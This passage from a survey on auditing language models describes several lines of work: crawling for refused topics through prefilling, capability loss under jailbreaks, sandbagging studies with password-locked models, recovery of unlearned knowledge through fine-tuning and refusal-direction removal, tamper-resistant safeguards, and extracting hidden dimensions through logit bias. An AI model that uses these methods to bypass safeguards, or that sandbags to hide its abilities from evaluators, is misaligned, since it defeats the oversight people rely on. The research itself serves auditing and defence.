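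These figures leave out partly correct replies, which would have been harder to classify. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased, it confessed after 51.6% of its truthful replies and only 20.5% of its untruthful ones, so a confession from that model was evidence that the reply had been truthful.

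### Listing the subjects a model refuses

Casademunt and colleagues began with 12 subjects they expected the models to censor. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, developed a method that needs no such list. Their crawler prefills a reply, or the reasoning before it, so that the model begins listing subjects it should avoid. The crawler removes duplicates and then checks each remaining subject without the prefilled text. It asks the model to write six requests about the subject, then sends those requests to the model. If the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them, the crawler adds the subject to its list and can use it to start another round.

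The check matters because a model prefilled to list forbidden subjects will list some whether or not it refuses to discuss them. Each listed subject is therefore only a candidate until the model refuses a normal request about it.

The researchers first tried the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data. The data covered 36 subjects, and the crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown, or 31 according to the abstract. Directly asking the model what it would not discuss found 28 and took fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. It found refusals on subjects such as Tibet, human rights and censorship itself, which direct questions had not revealed.

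Perplexity had retrained the DeepSeek model to remove its censorship and had found no political censorship on a fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit version, compressed to run more cheaply, still refused ten groups of subjects, mostly political, while the uncompressed version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the public service was running the compressed version. The company had tested a different version, so its result did not apply to the one customers were using. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

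A full list of censored subjects is useful because a low average refusal rate can hide a subject the model always refuses. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that a model refused only 9 of 120 prompts across 15 political categories, but those nine included all eight prompts about Tiananmen. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors.

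The crawler misses censorship that does not involve refusing. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that change the subject, leave out information or repeat the state's account. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese to successive Qwen models. Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models released in 2026 refused none. But the newer models averaged the maximum 5 out of 5 for following the Communist Party's narrative. Counting refusals could therefore make it look as if censorship had disappeared. The sample is small, and the scores come from a single AI judge. Frank found that such judges report political evasion two to three times as often as human raters do.

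### Whether the model "knows" what it says

In Casademunt and colleagues' test, neither the questions nor the honesty training supplied the missing facts, so the models must have learned them earlier. Honesty data written by the Qwen models generally worked better than data written by Western models, which makes it unlikely that the models were merely copying facts from a Western model during the honesty training.

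A model can learn a statement without treating it as true. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that text from state-controlled media appears in training data and can make models more favourable to the institutions it promotes. A Chinese model may therefore have learned both the official account and a foreign one. An ordinary question might bring out the official account, and a document about an unbiased AI might bring out the foreign one, even if the model doesn't "really" believe either. In the classification results, the models usually judged their own false replies to be false, which suggests that they distinguish the two accounts by accuracy. However, they may have been reacting partly to the style of official statements.

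Without using an exploit, Frank found that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. When a model gives the same facts under an exploit as it does in answer to a plain question in another language, role play is less likely to explain what it said under the exploit.

Role play is a particular concern when the prompt describes the speaker as unbiased and the official answer as censored. The model might invent a scandal because such a document would probably contain one. Casademunt and colleagues' fact-based scores would miss an invented claim that contradicted none of the reference facts, although the honesty score might detect it. An auditor could estimate how often the model invents scandals by asking about events that never took place.

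Editing a model's activations can also make it fabricate answers. Frank removed the direction associated with political sensitivity from four models. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its replies described the wrong event, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and only 1% were accurate. The other three models never substituted a wrong event. Frank concludes that removing the direction gives accurate answers in most models, but the number of accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32.

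The reference facts also have weaknesses. One American company's model produced them and another's checked them, so the two models may share errors or a point of view. Some of the facts are interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. A model that disagreed would get a lower honesty score. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 94 is partly circular, because the facts came from its own answers. These problems matter less for comparing methods on the same model than for judging how honest that model is.

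An auditor can check a model's statement about Tiananmen against photographs, witnesses and archives. The auditor may have no outside record of something only the developer knows, and then could not tell a recovered fact from a plausible invention.

### A fix would also protect the censorship

A user who wants accurate history would see the censorship as the fault and would want it fixed by retraining of the kind Perplexity attempted. A developer that has to comply with Chinese rules might instead want to stop the model from revealing what it is supposed to suppress. Ordinary safety training that teaches a model to return to a refusal after a prefilled opening makes it harder to obtain instructions for a weapon, but it could also make it harder to obtain an account of Tiananmen.

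It is unclear how far the protection would spread. Frank compared the directions for political sensitivity and for refusing harmful requests, and found them almost perpendicular in four of five models. Training that strengthens only refusals of harmful requests might therefore leave the censorship as easy to bypass as before. Blocking a method of attack, such as prefilled replies, would protect both the refusals and the censorship. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to circumvent, so strict censorship does not by itself prevent this kind of audit.

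A developer cannot patch published weights that people have already downloaded, so auditors can keep using honesty training on those copies even if every jailbreak stops working on newer models. But auditors cannot tell from an old copy how the current service behaves, and a company may add filters to the service that the downloaded model lacks.

Publishing the methods makes the vulnerabilities easier to fix. Casademunt and colleagues released their questions and code, which a developer could use to train a model to resist the test. Rager and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider public awareness more important, especially since prefilling attacks were already well known. A developer could also remove the facts from the pre-training data. Elicitation would then fail, and an auditor could not tell from the model's answers whether the developer had left the facts out deliberately.

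## Measuring abilities that a model refuses to show or conceals

Developers and regulators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model can score low even if it has the ability. It may refuse to answer, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Or its developer may have tried to remove the knowledge but only hidden it. Auditors can attack the model to get past these obstacles, as Casademunt and colleagues did with censored models. But measuring an ability requires an accurate score, so it matters whether the attack itself changes the model's performance.

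### Whether a jailbreak lowers the score

Only an expert can judge whether a jailbroken model's bomb instructions would work, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The researchers used system prompts or extra training to make Llama models refuse maths or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to involve bombs or drugs, and the model's own safety training made it refuse most of them. They also wrote a control version that replaced the bombs with things like unicorns, to check whether odd wording alone made the problems harder.

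They define the jailbreak tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

where *B* is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it does not refuse. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, the tax was 91%. The jailbroken model therefore got only about 8% of its answers right.

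Other attacks, such as retraining the model to answer again and many-shot jailbreaking, largely preserved its accuracy, so the refusal training had not destroyed the ability. But many-shot jailbreaking got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. An attack's success at getting answers did not predict how good the answers were. PAIR and a similar attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but they reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

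Researchers at Anthropic got a different result with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the question with a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under an automated attack that added text before the question but left the question unchanged.

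Zhu and colleagues used the same jailbreaks on every model, so their results are good evidence that stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues tested older models with mostly different attacks, some of which rewrote the text around each question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, so the loss they report is smaller than an auditor using one prompt would find.

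The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall and 21.8% on one that requires much more reasoning. In a preliminary trial, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task by an average of 40%. A jailbreak may therefore fairly measure what a strong model knows but understate what it can do over many steps.

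Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaking will make a model much less useful to an attacker. Auditors should treat a jailbroken model's score as a minimum estimate of its ability. If a jailbreak removes 33% of a model's score and leaves it at 60%, the model would score about 90% without the jailbreak.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares a developer that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. To study this problem, the researchers trained password-locked models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it does not. The password is a backdoor trigger that unlocks the model's full ability, so the researchers could measure that ability and then see how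 much of it they could recover without the password.

A little further training recovered most of the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one correct example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even if they had different passwords.

Correct examples may not exist if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert. The researchers therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to recognise a good answer. This often worked, but failed in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

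Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were locked, but in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic had auditors work this out themselves. In the main game, the auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
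|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on a hacking test | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |

In the first phase, the auditors mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts. They expected some prompts to produce a sudden improvement in a sandbagging model, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped harmless models as much or more. Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, aroused suspicion because the auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size. Cedar had learned to match Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes looked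 like those of a weak model. The auditors concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

Jailbreaks and user persona sampling did not help either, since the sandbagging models gave incriminating responses no more often than the harmless ones. White-box probes, which look for signs of deception in the activations, flagged Cedar. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

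The auditors exposed Cedar's hidden ability by training it repeatedly on a single correct answer from a test, after which it scored even higher than it did with its password. They ran out of time to try this training on the hacking test. The researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of the gain from training was therefore a poor guide to how much Oak had been hiding.

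Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on a reasoning test. Most models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe after one example, because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves.

Such gains are false positives only if the auditor wants to know whether a model is sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know what the model can do should also count gains by a model that isn't sandbagging, unless it merely copied the example. The researchers therefore recommend that developers train models on each test to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

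The training example has to come from the task being measured. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues found that training transferred easily between tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve any of their scores. The game involved too few models to estimate detection or false-positive rates. The researchers also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

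Auditors with white-box access can also try to disrupt sandbagging without teaching the model anything. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak. The best noise setting raised their scores by an average of 9% on tasks where they were sandbagging and 4% where they were not. This difference was too small for the method to be a reliable test for sandbagging.

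Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did better with a more targeted method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They told four open-weight models to answer correctly and then badly, and recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, had outputs that varied together. Sandbagging weakened the links within groups of heads. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random ones, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. However, the method requires comparing a model's honest behaviour with its sandbagging, so an auditor who does not know how to make the model answer honestly may be unable to use it.

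### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Some developers use further training, called unlearning, to try to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. If unlearning worked perfectly, no attack could recover that knowledge, so an auditor can test it by attacking the model.

Testing a model with prompts alone can give false reassurance that it has lost knowledge. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model's accuracy on material it was meant to forget fell from about 79% to almost zero, and jailbreaks and other prompts did not raise it. Retraining brought it back to 78%. But prompts sometimes work, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a study in which optimised suffixes recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

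Both kinds of attack can also make a model show knowledge it did not have before the attack. According to the survey, a search for a suffix can be powerful enough to produce an answer the model never learned, because the search keeps whatever text makes the right answer more likely. Retraining can teach the model the material again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it had been made to forget, then tested it on others that nobody could work out from the first set. This rules out the possibility that the retraining taught the model the tested facts again. For example, if a developer makes a model forget 100 people's birthdays, and retraining it on 80 of them brings back the other 20, the weights must still have held those 20. With the unlearning methods of the time, this retraining recovered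 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training.

Even retraining on harmless material can restore unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that training on a few public articles restored hazardous knowledge that the articles did not contain. *BLADE* (2026) presents a newer unlearning method that is still vulnerable to retraining on the forgotten material.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt-only attacks with tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, producing 65 models. They then tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each model, searching for attacks that worked on any question to avoid forcing out particular answers. The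 table shows how the best model from each method scored on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
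| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting raised the score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. An auditor with only black-box access would have missed this and judged the method almost completely effective. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. TAR was the exception, but it had cut the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

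Prompt attacks can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as its worst known answer, because auditors cannot try every prompt and someone may find a more effective one after release. Che and colleagues compare tampering with a model, such as by fine-tuning it, to testing a building with heavier loads than it will have to bear. If the model remains harmless even after fine-tuning, an undiscovered prompt is less likely to make it dangerous.

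When the researchers checked this reasoning against their results, they found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives the more cautious estimate of a model's abilities, but that estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models also came from the same Llama model.

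The estimate can also be too cautious. If a company keeps its model's weights private and does not let customers fine-tune it, most users could not recover knowledge that only retraining brings back. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it as the auditor did.

### Safeguards that resist auditors as well as attackers

An attacker can fine-tune a downloaded model or remove its refusal direction to obtain instructions for a weapon, so developers of open-weight models want safeguards that survive tampering. Auditors use the same techniques to find out whether the model could give such instructions, and a safeguard in the weights that stops attackers would also stop auditors. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a developer who wanted to hide a model's abilities from auditors could use a "self-destructing" model to defeat fine-tuning.

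SEAM, a safeguard of this kind, trains the model so that any later training step towards harmful answers also damages its general performance. TAR, which Che and colleagues tested as an unlearning method, can also protect refusals. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to keep refusing after them.

The safeguards SEAM and TAR suppressed harmful knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B without removing it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, added each safeguard to the model and then removed the refusal direction. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

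These figures are for a persistent attacker, because the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they chose a single version in advance, SEAM still failed on 58% of requests, but TAR failed on only 6%, about the same as with no attack. An auditor who edited the model once and then ran a long test on it would have learned almost nothing about what TAR was suppressing.

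Broader tests suggest that determined auditors can still overcome a model's safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra safeguards, including TAR. They tuned each attack separately for each model and excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite a review which found that developers often reported that their safeguards resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best safeguards withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

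Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe a stronger defence against removal of the refusal direction. Attackers find that direction by comparing a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, so INSEP trains the model to make the two groups overlap along it. For each layer, it measures how far apart they are as

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the groups' average positions along the direction, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 units apart and each variance is 1, *d* is 8. Moving the averages to within half a unit of each other reduces it to 0.125. The training lowers *d* while keeping the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model must then base its refusals on something other than the direction that the attacker removes.

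The researchers at J.P. Morgan tested INSEP on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how harmful Qwen2.5-7B's replies were under five attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No added safeguard | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard removal of the refusal direction | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Variant that also shifts the activations (ACE) | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Removal of several directions (SOM) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
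| Automated search for the best edit (Heretic) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Prefilling | 0.10 | 0.02 |

INSEP did not reduce the model's general knowledge. Across the eight models, it averaged 0.80 on a combined measure of safety, answer quality and retained knowledge, compared with 0.47 for the unprotected models and 0.56 for the best rival defence. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning or against attacks that search for a new direction in the protected model. They say it makes an attack harder but not impossible.

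Making a model harder to attack can hinder an auditor more than an attacker. An attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying for years, while an auditor may have only a few weeks before release. The auditors in the sandbagging game missed Oak because they ran out of time. An auditor could therefore give a low score to a model whose safeguard attackers break a month later. The risk is greatest when the model gives wrong answers instead of refusing, as models often do after unlearning.

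A developer with an unprotected version of its model does not need a jailbreak to get past refusals, so it loses little information by strengthening the released model. Brugere and colleagues added INSEP to a finished model, and Kuo and colleagues did the same with TAR and SEAM. In each case, the developer can measure the model's abilities before adding the safeguard. Zhu and colleagues similarly ran their agent task on a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing.

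That reply does not cover sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on purpose may do so before anyone adds a safeguard. It also does not show whether unlearning worked. A high score before unlearning shows what knowledge the model had, but someone still has to attack the finished model to find out how much of it remains.

Outsiders usually receive only the protected model, so they have to accept the developer's account of the earlier test unless the developer also gives them the unprotected version. Nikolić and colleagues ask companies to give researchers that version. Without it, an outsider has to break the safeguard to check a claim that an open-weight model is harmless, so a better safeguard makes the claim harder to check.

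## Interface features that developers withdrew

An auditor without a model's weights can use only the features the developer offers to the public. Developers sometimes stop an attack by removing or restricting one of these features. Auditors then lose the feature too, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### How output scores revealed a model's size

OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in 2024 after *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could measure a model's hidden dimension, which both companies kept secret. The hidden dimension is the number of values a model uses to represent the text just before it chooses the next token. Larger models usually have a larger hidden dimension.

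The model multiplies these values by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × hidden values

The matrix *W* has *l* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *h* columns, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

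The scores therefore cannot vary independently. Suppose a tiny model has two hidden values, *a* and *b*, and three tokens with the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the possible outputs lie on a two-dimensional plane in three-dimensional space. Anyone who sees enough outputs can work out that the model has only two hidden values.

A model's hidden dimension is the number of outputs needed before every new one is a combination of the earlier ones. Rounding errors make that count unreliable, so the researchers collected the scores for many random prompts and looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. The method came within one of the true figure for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

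No commercial service returned the scores of all tokens. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could combine the two features to work out the remaining scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports tests on five OpenAI models, carried out with the company's permission. The researchers found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of one or two dollars each. Nobody had previously confirmed these sizes. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800 to measure. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

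Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have inflated the count. Most known models with that dimension had about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number per token. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than either guess.

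### The same weakness as an audit tool

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might prefer to keep the weakness as a feature. Each model's outputs occupy their own region of the space of possible scores, so the region can be used to identify the model. In one test, an output from a checkpoint of a small Pythia model matched that checkpoint but not the ones saved just before and after it.

A company cannot use a system prompt to hide a model from this test, although system prompts defeated some of the fingerprints based on adversarial prompts. The prompt changes the hidden values but not the matrix, so the outputs stay in the same region. The test also helps a customer interpret a silent update. If only the scores change, the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A change in the region as well means that the provider has altered the final layer.

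A match is strong evidence that a service runs a particular model, but a mismatch does not show that the model is original, because a copier can evade the test by training the model slightly further. An owner looking for modified copies would do better with LLMPrint, which uses hundreds of slight preferences.

### What the restrictions removed

According to their web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

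The attack remained possible but became more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the region of possible outputs for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $500 with log-probabilities and more than $16,000 without them. A customer who wanted to check for silent updates every month probably would not pay the higher price, though a well-funded competitor might pay it once.

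OpenAI's change also affected people who weren't studying the size of its models. One researcher was using the scores to measure how well a chat model could guess a writer's sex or sexuality from an essay, and found that all their code had suddenly stopped working.

Some possible defences would have been worse for auditors. Carlini and colleagues describe adding random values to the final layer so that a model appears wider than it is. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions. Auditors can at least tell when an interface rejects a query, but this defence would give them a convincing wrong answer.

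In 2023, OpenAI had already withdrawn a related combination of features that let customers ask the interface to repeat their prompt and show the log-probability of each token in it. A novelist could have used it to submit a passage from a book and calculate how likely the model was to reproduce it, as Cooper and colleagues later did with open-weight models. The novelist now has to request the passage many times and count how often the model reproduces it.

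Log-probabilities alone can still reveal the number format in which a model computes its scores. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed this in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, using only 20 log-probabilities from a single query. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. A customer could use this test to notice that a provider had switched to cheaper, less precise arithmetic, although the rest of the model may use a different format from the final scores.

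That test is also becoming unusable, because the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not expose log-probabilities. The grey-box version of LLMPrint does not work on these models for the same reason. The black-box version still works but needs far more queries. Tests that use only a model's text answers, such as extracting a system prompt by asking for it, are unaffected.

### Anthropic's restrictions in 2026

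Anthropic removed several features from its interface in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and two outside accounts. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by the developer ProAndMax, describes the end of prefilling. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, describes the changes in Opus 4.7.

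| Model | Date | New restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 models | Early 2026 | Customers cannot prefill a reply |
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Customers cannot change temperature and related sampling settings |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Customers cannot prefill a reply or turn reasoning off |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | The interface rejects sampling settings other than the defaults |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | New accounts cannot edit the conversation before a reasoning block |
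| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | The interface can reject prefilled replies and sampling settings |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | No account can edit the conversation before a reasoning block |

### Prefilling

According to ProAndMax, prefilling ended with no deprecation period, and requests that used it returned an error. Anthropic had earlier promoted the feature to customers as a "powerful technique". Its release notes for Fable 5 and Haiku 5.5 mention the restriction without giving a reason.

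Customers who used prefilling to control the format of a reply have alternatives. Anthropic's migration guide recommends structured outputs, which make the model follow a fixed format. ProAndMax wrote a program that turns the prefilled words into an instruction to begin the reply with them.

An auditor needs to control how a model's reply begins, and neither instructions nor forms fully provide that control. The model can refuse an instruction to begin with certain words, and it can give false answers in a form it has to fill in.

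An outsider therefore can no longer use prefilling to look for a planted secret in a new Claude model. Rager and colleagues' crawler also cannot run on such a model in its original form, because the crawler prefills the start of a list of forbidden subjects. An auditor can still ask the model directly what it will not discuss, but may miss subjects the crawler would have found.

It is hard to say how much the loss of prefilling matters in a realistic audit. Prefilling worked well on two of the three secrets that Cywiński and colleagues planted, but on its own it added almost nothing in AuditBench.

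All of these methods still work on open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the interface. Auditors could also keep prefilling older Claude models for a while, but Anthropic has been retiring them. It withdrew Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and in later release notes it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November.

### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, exclude unlikely tokens.

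Training text is harder to extract when developers lock these settings. An outsider who cannot lower the temperature to favour the most probable continuation can still test for memorised text by sampling repeatedly, but this takes more queries and may miss passages that the model has memorised less firmly.

Fingerprints based on random choices, such as Bruckner's test and the black-box version of LLMPrint, should still work because they can use the default settings. Fixed settings might even help, because a customer who sees the pattern change can be more confident that the model rather than the temperature has changed. However, an auditor would have to discard any reference data collected at a different temperature.

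Anthropic does not explain this restriction in its release notes either. The restriction could benefit the company in at least two ways. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could leak a model's scores, even without logit bias. Anthropic also notes that text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written, if the customer changes the sampling settings. But the company gives neither as its reason, and it restricted the settings on Opus 4.7 months before it began watermarking that model's text.

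### Edits to a conversation that contains reasoning

Newer Claude models reason before they answer. The interface returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", and the customer's software sends these back with the next message so that the model can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now checks whether the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages have changed since the model produced each block, and rejects the request if any have. A customer can choose to have the block removed instead, and the model then answers without it.

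Anthropic says it made this change to prevent distillation. It says that people who extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, often through thousands of fake accounts, commonly edit earlier turns. A model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make some of them, such as adding tools mid-conversation.

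Its examples are all from software development, but auditors can use edits too. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan assistant treats foreign applicants differently. The assistant reasons about an application and asks a follow-up question. The auditor then changes the applicant's nationality in the first message, keeps the assistant's reasoning and compares the two decisions. The new check rejects this request. If the auditor removes the reasoning instead, they cannot tell whether a different decision resulted from the nationality or from the missing reasoning.

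The auditor can still hold separate conversations about a local and a foreign applicant. But the model generates new reasoning each time, so the auditor needs many conversations to distinguish the effect of nationality from random variation. This method can detect discrimination, but it can't identify the step in a long conversation where it arises.

A second restriction makes it harder for one auditor to check another's work. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use it. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move to new accounts after a ban. It also prevents an auditor at another organisation from resuming the conversation with the original reasoning, even with a complete transcript.

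Customers can also no longer turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests lowering the model's effort setting instead. An auditor can therefore compare the model's answers with more or less reasoning, but not without any.

The check on edits does not affect single-message tests, which include most fingerprints, requests for a system prompt and the first step of extracting a book. It also does not affect the hidden instructions that ICML placed in papers, because those arrive in a document rather than through an edit to the conversation.

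### What Anthropic still tests

Anthropic can still use the features it has withdrawn from customers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, describes an audit in which another AI model investigated Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 sessions, two for each scenario. The investigator could prefill Sonnet 5's replies, have it write as someone other than the Assistant, and rewind a conversation to try a different path. A third model then scored Sonnet 5's behaviour on several dozen measures.

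One measure, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", scored how badly Sonnet 5 behaved after the investigator wrote one or more complete harmful turns as if the model had already produced them. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic describes the rate as low. It presents the scores only in a chart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. It also cautions that the scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models, so outsiders have little basis for judging how low the rate is.

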